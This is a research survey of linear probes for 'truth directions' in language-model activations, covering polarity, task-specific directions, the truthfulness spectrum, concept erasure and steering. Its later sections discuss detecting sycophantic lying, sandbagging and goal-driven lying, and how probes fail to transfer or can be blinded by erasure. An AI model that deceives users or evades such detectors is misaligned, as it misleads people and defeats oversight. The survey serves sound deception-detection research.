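Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested the predictions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. He wrote each fact in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. He computed t_A and t_N from the differences of means, then took t_G as the direction of their sum and t_P as the direction of their difference. He chose layer 14 using only the affirmative statements and tested on facts he left out of the fit.

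| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between t_A and t_N | −0.415 |
| AUROC of the affirmative direction on affirmative statements | 0.981 |
| AUROC of the affirmative direction on negated statements | 0.079 |
| AUROC of t_G on negated statements | 0.954 |

The affirmative direction is almost perfect on one polarity and almost perfectly wrong on the other, while t_G handles negated statements well. A negative cosine means that t_P is the longer vector. If the two are perpendicular, the formula gives

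|t_G| / |t_P| = √((1 − 0.415) / (1 + 0.415)) ≈ 0.64

so the general component is about two-thirds as long as the polarity-sensitive one. If they are not perpendicular, the ratio is somewhere between 0.64 and 1. A ratio of 0.64 would also mean that a difference-of-means probe needs more than about 29% negated statements in its training data before it stops inverting. At 0.64, the general component is shorter but still long enough to classify nearly every negated statement correctly, because what matters for t_G is how far apart true and false statements lie compared with the noise along that direction.

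The lengths and angles don't fully predict the AUROCs. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both polarities, and that t_A and t_N are equally long. An AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and a cosine of −0.415 would then imply an AUROC of about 0.20 on negated ones. The measured AUROC is 0.079, a stronger inversion, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for this model.

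Vicidomini also looked for a second dimension in affirmative statements alone and found none. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, a classifier had an AUROC of 0.938 with one direction and 0.931 with two. The second dimension appeared only in data with both affirmative and negated statements, where a method that did not use polarity labels recovered nearly the same t_P. These results come from one small model, but they agree with what Bürger and colleagues found in larger ones.

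### How this differs from one general direction

t_G works on both polarities, as supporters of a single general truth direction would predict. The two views differ on t_P. Bürger and colleagues consider it a regular part of how models represent truth, while Bao and colleagues think the misalignment between affirmative and general directions fades as models become more capable.

In terms of the equation, the cosine between the affirmative and general directions, if t_G and t_P are perpendicular, is

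cos(t_A, t_G) = |t_G| / √(|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

It approaches 1 as t_P shrinks. Bao and colleagues therefore expected TTPD to have no advantage in capable models, and left it out of their main comparison. To check this, they applied TTPD to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in Llama-3.1-8B. The spread of its outputs and the reliability of its probabilities resembled those of a difference-of-means probe, both there and in several other settings.

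We can infer little about the size of t_P from that resemblance. A difference-of-means probe fitted on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements points along t_G, as the formula for mixed training data shows. TTPD and such a probe should therefore behave alike whether t_P is large or small. Showing that t_P has faded requires fitting a probe on affirmative statements alone and testing it on negated ones, as Bao and colleagues did in their main experiments.

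### What the two directions represent

The product τp is an exclusive-or of truth and negation. It is +1 when a statement is true or negated but not both, and −1 otherwise. No weighted sum of a truth score and a polarity score can reproduce it. Any such sum, aτ + bp + c, averages c both over the two cases where τp is +1 and over the two where it is −1, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. This is why t_P needs its own dimension.

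The exclusive-or has a simple meaning here, because the sign of τp shows whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed. A model that represents Marks and Tegmark's "close association" would therefore produce a component like t_P without computing an exclusive-or. The least-squares fit cannot distinguish these interpretations, since both give the same numbers for all four statements.

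A similar doubt applies to t_G. In an online discussion of the paper, Kretschmar asked whether t_G is an elementary feature of the model or a mixture of others. One possible component he suggested was the exclusive-or of "is true" and "is French". All the statements used to find t_G are in English, where this feature is identical to truth. The fit would therefore include it in t_G, and its contribution would reverse on French text.

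The two-dimensional fit can have the same problem as a probe trained only on affirmative statements. Suppose a third number, q, is +1 for English and −1 for French, and activations contain a term τq t_L for some vector t_L. A fit on English statements alone would return t_G + t_L as its "general" direction, just as a fit on affirmative statements alone returns t_G + t_P. Any property that is constant across the training data could hide a component of this kind, and the fit would not reveal it.

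Bürger replied that he and his colleagues could not rule this out, since nobody can test every possible change of context. His main evidence was that t_G generalizes. It was learned from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, but it works reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement and other final tokens such as an exclamation mark. He considered the lying scenarios the most significant change of context, and agreed that it would take many more tests to be confident that t_G represents an elementary feature.

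The reply is reasonable but limited. Each successful transfer shows that any component that reverses in that context is too small to spoil the readout. The component may still be present, since an affirmative probe ranks negated statements correctly even when t_P is only slightly shorter than t_G. Kretschmar's question therefore matters more for a detector used in a new context, where a hidden component might be large, than for one used in contexts like those already tested.

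### Statements that are neither true nor false

The general-direction and two-dimensional views both place true and false statements of the same polarity at opposite ends of a line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) question this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, because a model also encounters statements it has no basis for judging, and a classifier with two labels has to call them true or false anyway.

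To get such statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names that resemble real ones, checked that they did not exist, and used them in sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They made similar statements about medicines and the meanings of words, and combined them with true and false statements about real things, in both affirmative and negated forms. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters.

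The natural way to extend the equation to these statements is to set τ = 0. It then predicts an activation at μ, halfway between true and false, where a probe's score would be uncertain. But in Llama-3-8B, a difference-of-means probe gave most of the statements about invented cities scores typical of true or false ones. The equation would need at least one more term to describe the statements about invented cities.

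Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method fits three probes, one each to separate true, false, and "neither" statements from everything else. It uses every token instead of only the last, and combines the three results. On city statements it scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in every model on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The difference-of-means probe, which they allowed to output "neither" when its score was ambiguous or unusual, scored between 0.60 and 0.80.

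They then compared the direction for "true" with the direction for "false". They argue that the cosine between the two would be about −1 if truth and falsehood were exact opposites. The measured cosine was less negative, especially for their better probe. They also computed an effective rank of 1.93, on a scale where 1 means the two directions lie on one line and 2 means they are perpendicular. They conclude that models represent truth and falsehood as related but distinct signals.

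The third kind of statement may produce this result by itself. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 3), then truth and falsehood are exact opposites. A probe that points from the average of the other two groups to the true statements has direction (1.5, −1.5), and the corresponding probe for false statements has direction (−1.5, −1.5). These are perpendicular because each also points away from the "neither" group. Two probes that are not opposite are therefore good evidence that "neither" lies off the line between true and false, but weak evidence that true and false are not opposite ends of that line. Data with only true and false statements of one polarity has just two group means, which always lie on a line.

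Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested TTPD along with other methods. It did moderately well on the topic it was trained on, transferred poorly to the others, and often classified "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence. Its low score is partly due to these statements, which TTPD was not designed to handle. Its training data included none, though a lie detector in real use would encounter them. The algorithm as their paper describes it also fits labels from activations, whereas Bürger and colleagues fit activations from labels. The two procedures can give different directions, so the test may not be entirely fair to the original.

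TTPD did much better in a steering experiment. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave models the beginning of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the last activation one way or the other along a truth direction. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending of the same length, relative to measurement noise. The effect was 0.155 for the difference-of-means direction, 0.411 for TTPD and 0.439 for their own "true" direction. The TTPD direction influenced what the models wrote next almost as much as the best alternative, although it was much worse at classifying statements as true, false or neither.

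## The view that each task has its own truth direction

On this view, the direction that separates right from wrong answers in trivia is largely unrelated to the one for arithmetic, and no single direction works well enough for both to count as general. Probes should then transfer only between similar tasks. Most of the evidence comes from answers that models write themselves.

### Probes for different kinds of question

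Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the argument in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They fitted probes on four models' answers to questions from ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. They read the activation at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, because probes worked better there than at the end of the response.

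Most of these probes did better than chance on other datasets, but a much simpler measure of confidence, the lowest output score that the model gave to any token of its answer, usually did about as well. The probes beat it mainly when they were trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several distinct notions of truth. Their transfer scores don't count inversion as a failure. They replaced each AUROC *a* with the larger of *a* and 1 − *a*, so a completely inverted probe gets a perfect score, although someone using it on a new task wouldn't know to reverse it.

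Azizian and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation. Three of their seven tasks (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) mainly test general knowledge. SQuAD asks about a supplied passage, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K are arithmetic word problems. They used three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the token that ends the answer.

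Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge tasks, but little to or from biology and arithmetic. The cosine between two tasks' probes was usually below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Pairs of probes with higher cosines transferred better between their tasks, with a correlation of 0.59. In Azizian and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, and right and wrong answers differed little by comparison. The clusters are weak evidence for separate truth directions, however, because a task can shift all its activations by the same amount without changing the direction from wrong answers to right ones.

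### Why a low cosine proves little

Azizian and colleagues call probes near-orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5, which is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Even 0.3 is a substantial overlap, far above the roughly 0.02 expected by chance in a space with this many dimensions.

A numerical example shows how probes with a truly low cosine can still agree almost perfectly. Suppose that two probes both give a weight of 1 to a direction along which activations have a standard deviation of 10. Each probe also has a vector of other weights, of length 3, in directions where the standard deviation is only 0.1, and these two vectors are perpendicular. The cosine between the probes is

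1 / (1 + 3²) = 0.1

The shared part of their scores has a standard deviation of 10, while the separate parts have standard deviations of only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The correlation between the two sets of scores is therefore

10² / (10² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.999

Real activations are uneven in this way. Each activation in one model has 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimated that the data effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions. They argue that the correlation Azizian and colleagues found was modest (0.59) because it was based on plain cosine similarity.

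Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which set most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they kept. But when several coordinates carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can decide which. Probes for two tasks could therefore rely on the same information but share few coordinates. Failed transfer between tasks is stronger evidence for separate truth directions than either comparison.

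### Leaving one task out

A probe fitted on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh task itself, whichever task was held out. This suggests that narrow training data is not the whole problem. A more flexible classifier, which chose among 16 small neural networks for each input, did no better. Six tasks is a small number, but Liu and colleagues, who used 14, also got only about 70% accuracy on the kinds of task they held out.

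Azizian and colleagues then tried to rebuild each task's direction from the other six:

θ_α = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

Here θ₁ to θ₆ are the probes for the other tasks, and the only fitted parameters are the six numbers α and a threshold. The rebuilt probe did worse than the task's own probe, so the task's best direction lies at least partly outside the span of the other six.

It doesn't follow that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose that each task's direction is g + sᵢ, where g is a general component and sᵢ is specific to the task, and that all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. Any two tasks then have a cosine of 0.5. The best combination of six is an equal mixture, in which the specific parts partly average out, and its cosine with the seventh direction is

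1 / (√(1 + 1/6) × √2) ≈ 0.65

The rebuilt probe would fall short even though the general component is as large as the specific one.

A probe fitted on all seven tasks together did only slightly worse than the separate probes, and so did a probe made by summing the separate probes' weights. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another in the sum. Directions that point in opposing ways would interfere, but positive overlap brings the sum closer to each direction. If every pair of seven unit vectors has cosine *c*, their sum has a cosine of √((1 + 6*c*)/7) with each one, which is 0.38 for perpendicular directions and 0.76 when *c* is 0.5. The success of the sum is therefore compatible with a general component.

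The failure on new tasks matters in practice. Azizian and colleagues wanted at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task to pass as correct. With an ordinary threshold, 34% passed on average, and around 70% passed on some tasks. A more cautious way of setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

### Correct answers and true statements

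The wrong answers in Azizian and colleagues' data are the model's own mistakes, so their probes may track difficulty or confidence instead of truth.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado and Hawthorne (2025) read activations from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after the question but before the model had written anything. A direction fitted on trivia questions predicted whether the coming answer would be correct. It carried over to other knowledge datasets but did poorly on mathematical reasoning, which resembles the pattern that Azizian and colleagues found. Scores along the direction were also strongly related to whether a model replied "I don't know", so the direction seems to capture confidence as well.

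Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that probes perform better at the answer than at the end of the question, by an amount that depends on the task. On TriviaQA, probes of Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer. For mathematics, the figures were 0.72 and 0.92. A probe for trivia may therefore rely largely on whether the model can answer the question, while a probe for mathematics gains more from the particular answer. If so, poor transfer between them would be unsurprising even if the model had a general truth direction.

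Surface features of an answer can also reveal whether it is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* had models write the conclusions of logical arguments, and compared probes with ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the text features predicted correctness on new material with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.82 for the probe, because wrong answers were often fragments. But when models instead judged conclusions that the researchers supplied, the probe reached 0.96 on logical structures absent from its training data, even in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Some of this accuracy came from how plausible the conclusion sounded, since a probe still reached 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises.

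Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question can rule out question difficulty as an explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this in models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when answers to different questions were compared, but they still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question. So activations carry information about particular answers, but a test that pools many questions can't isolate it.

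Part of the dispute therefore arises because studies measure different quantities. A model could have one direction for the truth of statements it reads and several for the likelihood that its own answers are correct. But the difference between reading and writing doesn't explain every failure to generalize. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) only partly confirmed earlier findings when they used more realistic true and false statements, and they found that generalizing to datasets built from a model's own answers was even harder.

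### Choosing between supplied answers

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test whether tasks still have different directions when the model only reads the answers. If they do, the model's own errors can't be the reason. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged the differences, usually over 50 questions. Because the right and wrong answers follow the same question, the question's difficulty largely cancels out.

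They found directions for ARC-Challenge (school science questions), high-school biology from MMLU, and TruthfulQA. In Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, no two of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.16 in absolute value. Some similarities were higher in Gemma-2-2B (0.30 between ARC and TruthfulQA, 0.25 between ARC and biology) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.31 between ARC and biology, 0.17 between ARC and TruthfulQA).

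The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the directions to choose answers instead of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a text.

| Test | Source of direction | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | ARC | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
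| MMLU biology | Same task | 0.0 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Same task | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag | ARC | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| HellaSwag | Same task | +6.4 | −4.7 | −16.4 |

The biology results count against the idea that each task needs its own direction. In all three models, the ARC direction did better on biology than the biology direction did, even though the two had a low cosine. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small MMLU sets used to find directions, with only 10 to 30 questions per subject. Noise from such small samples also lowers the cosine. If two noisy estimates of the same direction each have a cosine of 0.5 with it, and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is only about 0.25. A fair comparison for the cosine between two tasks' directions would be the cosine between directions from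 two separate samples of one task.

TruthfulQA gives this view better support, since its own direction beat the ARC direction by at least 25 points in every model. But Armstrong and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA direction as separating well-calibrated answers from overconfident ones, which isn't quite the same as truth. HellaSwag is harder to interpret, because even its own direction did worse than the model's probabilities in two of the three models.

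The ARC direction also failed on answers that a model had written. Armstrong and colleagues had the model produce five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to pick one. The picks were 35.3% accurate, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answers. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the change from short exam answers to full sentences. Bao and colleagues had some success in filtering trivia answers with a probe fitted on simple statements, so probes sometimes transfer better than this from text a model reads to text it writes.

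### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can also fail because the model no longer separates true from false well. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements and question-answer pairs by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, reordering the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, negating them, or translating them. They fitted new probes on each altered version and tested them on the same kind of text, so a drop in AUROC can't come from using a probe on unfamiliar data.

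Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. The score fell as errors, punctuation and unusual word order made the text less predictable to the model, and neural-network probes showed the same decline as linear ones. Translation also lowered the score, even though it didn't make the text less predictable. Among the models tested on these statements, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the steepest decline and Gemma-3-4B had almost none. Haller and colleagues chose each probe's layer using the original text, so their method would overstate the loss if probes work better on the altered text at another layer.

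These results make it harder to build a reliable detector, but they don't show that each task has its own direction. If a probe fitted on the altered text can't separate true from false at some layer, neither a task-specific direction nor a general one will work there. With negation, however, new probes separated true from false statements as well as they did for the originals. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes, not the model's representations, which fits the two-dimensional account of those failures.

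## The view that truth directions range from general to specific

Ying and colleagues propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, that one model can contain truth directions that work in every domain, in a few, or in only one. A domain here is a kind of truth or lying, such as facts about fictional worlds or answers changed to please a user. Fitting a probe on one domain produces a mixture of these directions, in whatever proportions best separate the training examples.

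If truth directions range from general to specific, the same model can supply evidence both for the view that there is a single general direction and for the view that directions are specific to each domain. A probe may fail in a new domain even though a general direction exists, as supporters of the first view had already argued. A probe may also transfer well without revealing specific directions that exist, because it can work without them. This second point is newer, and checking it requires a way to remove the general directions and see what remains.

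### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five kinds of truth.

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water has the formula H₂O | Water has the formula CO₂ |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
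| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information "is not wrong" | Telling a jury the correct information "is wrong" |

Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote the claims for every set except the ethical one, about 1,200 of each kind, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. Each claim appears as the model's reply to a user who asks for a fact. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset, with the model's verdict as the reply. The probes use the average activation over the reply instead of the activation at the last token.

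Gemini made the false versions in several ways, such as adding "not" or changing a number or name. This variety makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting one kind of edit. But the true versions are mostly affirmative, so "not" still tends to mark a false claim, and polarity may account for a little of the probes' success.

For sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU. They then asked again, adding the biography of an invented expert who suggested an answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the expert's, the reply counted as a lie. In the honest counterpart, the expert suggested the model's original answer and the model repeated it. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

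Calling the changed answer a lie assumes that the model still represents its first answer as correct. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so a model might change its estimate of the answer as well as its reply. Llama-3.3-70B deferred to the expert in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had given its first answer a high probability, as one would expect if some of the changes were real revisions. To limit this problem, Ying and colleagues kept only questions where the model gave its first answer a probability above 0.5. Keeping only questions it had first answered correctly gave similar results.

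In the last new set, the user expects false statements. The prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and the reply is a true or false statement. A false reply counts as honest because it does what the user asked, and a true reply counts as a lie. Ying and colleagues also used three sets from earlier work in which models lie in pursuit of a goal. These cover insider trading, role-play, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

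### Transfer in Llama-3.3-70B

The main results come from logistic regression probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Probe fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New examples from that domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
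| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another and to some of the three older lying sets. This transfer is something of a best case, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type that transferred best among the five. Probes from earlier studies also failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, so the failure doesn't depend on the new training data.

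The reversed labels explain much of the 0.28 AUROC. A probe fitted on the expectation-inverted set that relied only on literal truth would learn to score false claims above true ones, so its AUROC on ordinary true and false claims would be near 0. A probe that relied only on whether the reply does what the user wants would have an AUROC near 1, since a user who asks for a fact wants a true one. The actual result is closer to the first case, and flipping the probe's sign would give an AUROC of 0.72 for literal truth.

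The joint probe's success is the main evidence for a general direction that single-domain probes only partly recover. But the joint probe has to score a true statement high after a request for a fact and low after a request to play a dishonest person. The statement is literally true in both cases, so the probe can't be measuring literal truth alone. Its direction is closer to honesty by the standards of the conversation, and it could be a sum of several narrower directions, as in the summed probe that worked well for Azizian and colleagues.

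The joint probe was also trained on examples from every domain, so it wasn't tested on domains left out of its training, as the probes of Liu and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues were. Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on the most varied data available, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

### A cosine weighted by variance

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions with the variance-weighted cosine mentioned earlier, known as the Mahalanobis cosine. For probes a and b it is

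cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. If Σ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary cosine.

Take two probes in two dimensions, a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposed. Now suppose that the two numbers in an activation vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The weighted cosine is

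(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (100 × 1² + 1 × 3²) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

The probes mostly agree on these data because the number on which they differ hardly varies. On data with the two variances swapped, the weighted cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, is about −1.00. Two probes can therefore agree in one domain and disagree in another, which a single ordinary cosine cannot show.

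For each pair of domains, Ying and colleagues compared the transferred probe with one fitted on the test domain. In this comparison, as mentioned earlier, a straight line relating cosine to AUROC had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 with the weighted cosine and 0.56 with the ordinary one.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later worked out why the line is so straight. Let *s* be the gap between the transferred probe's average scores for true and false items, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the groups are equally large, the scores are normally distributed, and the probe fitted on the test domain separates it almost perfectly, then

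AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

weighted cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| *s* | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

AUROC and the weighted cosine level off at similar rates as *s* grows, so the relationship between them is nearly linear: AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × weighted cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found an R² of at least 0.93 across three models and several layers, for truth, gender classification and general language tasks. R² was lower, at 0.79, when the comparison probe was a difference of means. With the ordinary cosine, R² fell as low as 0.06.

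The relationship follows mathematically whenever those conditions hold, so the 0.98 isn't separate evidence about how models represent truth. The weighted cosine also doesn't help much in predicting failures, because computing it requires labelled examples from the new domain, and anyone with those can test the probe directly.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes whatever lets a linear probe predict a concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which does this one direction at a time:

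1. Fit a linear probe w for the concept.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along w, so that h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w. The probe now gives every activation the same score, zero.
3. Fit a new probe on the altered activations and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no new probe does better than guessing.

Each direction that INLP finds is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because the altered activations no longer vary along the earlier directions. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier at first distinguished words with male and female associations perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. INLP therefore prevents linear probes from detecting a concept but doesn't necessarily remove it.

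In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) fitted a second truth probe perpendicular to the first and found that it still did better than chance. They concluded that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction.

A second successful probe doesn't always mean a second feature, though. Suppose the first number in an activation is the sum of truth, interference from the topic, and a little noise, and the second number is the topic alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so w = (1, −1). If the average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), removing w moves them to (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). A new probe along (1, 1) can still partly separate the groups, so INLP finds two truth directions even though the model has only one truth feature.

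The same seems to happen in real data. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the gender experiment but removed only the direction between the two class means. This single step hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one step can be enough. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by their average loss, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The LEACE method makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that separates the class means, and then undoes the rescaling. For two classes, the result is

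h′ = h − δ × (w·(h − μ)) / (w·δ)

where μ is the overall mean, δ is the difference between the class means, and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the direction that best separates the classes once correlated noise is taken into account. In the topic example, δ = (2, 0) and w = (1, −1), so LEACE turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₂, h₂). Truth is gone and the topic is intact.

LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left some of the information behind. However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept after LEACE, and that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, since AUROC depends on how pairs of items rank.

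### Removing the general directions first

Ying and colleagues used INLP despite its excess, because they wanted a list of accurate directions and not the smallest possible edit. Their procedure, stratified INLP, has two stages:

1. Fit a probe on all domains together, remove its direction and repeat. This gives several perpendicular directions that work across domains.
2. Starting from what remains, run INLP separately on each domain. This gives directions for that domain alone.

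Between these stages they also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. In the main text they list 14 shared directions (five for all domains, three for the four kinds of factual and logical truth, and six for definitional, empirical and fictional truth), followed by four specific directions per domain. Captions in the appendix give 21 or 22 shared directions, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

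The first general direction was between 85% accurate (on logical claims) and 100% accurate (on insider trading), and the next four also did well across domains. After the shared directions were removed, probes could still separate true from false within a domain. Most of the directions these probes found were accurate in that domain and close to chance in the others. An ordinary probe would not have revealed these specific directions, because probes for the five kinds of truth transfer so well across domains.

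This is direct evidence that both general and specific directions exist, but weaker evidence of what they represent. The five general directions need not be five separate features, because INLP can split one feature into several directions, as in the topic example. For the specific directions, any quirk that distinguishes true from false items in one dataset, such as a pattern in the false logical claims Gemini wrote, would also produce a direction that works only on that dataset. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written data may contain such misleading features. Testing the directions on new examples of the same kind of truth, written by people or a different model, would help distinguish a specific truth direction from an artifact of the data.

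They looked for directions of intermediate generality by using LEACE to erase one of the five domains of truth and then fitting new probes on the altered activations. Performance on the erased domain fell to chance. Probes for the other domains remained almost perfect on their own domains, so they did not depend on what LEACE had removed. But they now transferred well to some domains and failed on others, depending on both the erased domain and the training domain. If all transfer relied on one general direction, erasing it should have damaged transfer everywhere.

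Ying and colleagues then calculated which set of shared and specific subspaces would best reproduce these scores. They treated a probe's success in another domain as the sum of its reliance on every subspace the two domains share, and treated erasing a domain as deleting every subspace it uses. The best fit gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains, and relatively little to fully general or fully specific ones. This calculation is rather rough, because with two classes LEACE removes only one direction, which may be much less than every subspace a domain uses. The calculation also doesn't allow negative reliance, so it can't describe inversion.

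### Before and after chat training

Chat models start as base models, which only predict text, and are then post-trained to follow instructions and produce responses people prefer. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models to see when sycophantic lying becomes separate from other falsehoods. They fitted probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lying.

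| Model | AUROC in base version | AUROC in chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama-8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Probe directions were also more similar in the base versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The pattern also held in a smaller Llama model, but in two Qwen models it appeared only with stronger regularization, which penalizes large probe weights. Transfer was modest even in the base models. The comparison shows that geometry and behaviour both differ between the versions, but it doesn't show that one difference causes the other.

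Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes that sycophancy and other falsehoods rely on distinct mechanisms. In 12 models, 40% to 87% of the attention heads that responded most strongly to a user's wrong opinion were also among those that responded most strongly to false statements. Probes fitted on the sycophancy data detected false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

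However, the two studies measure different things. Pandey compares prompts in which the user is right with prompts in which the user is wrong, and reads the activation before the model answers, so his probe learns to detect a user's mistake, which is close to detecting a false statement. The probes in the Llama comparison read the model's reply and are meant to detect whether the model abandoned an earlier answer. Pandey instead attributes the poor transfer to probes that use the whole activation and so pick up features of one task. That explanation is doubtful, because his appendix describes the probes that reached 0.83 to 0.85 as logistic regressions on the whole activation too.

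In an experiment that bears more directly on post-training, he trained two models to prefer answers that correct a mistaken user. Their sycophancy fell by 93% and 46%, but the AUROC for transfer from sycophancy to false statements changed by less than 0.026. This training was much lighter than full post-training, which may still have larger effects on the geometry.

### Steering with general and specific directions

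Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions from the two-stage procedure affect what a model outputs. They gave Llama-8B 1,024 factual questions and compared its probability for the correct answer with its probability for a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name:

diff = log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

They then added a fixed multiple of a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in diff. A positive change means the model favours the correct answer more strongly than before.

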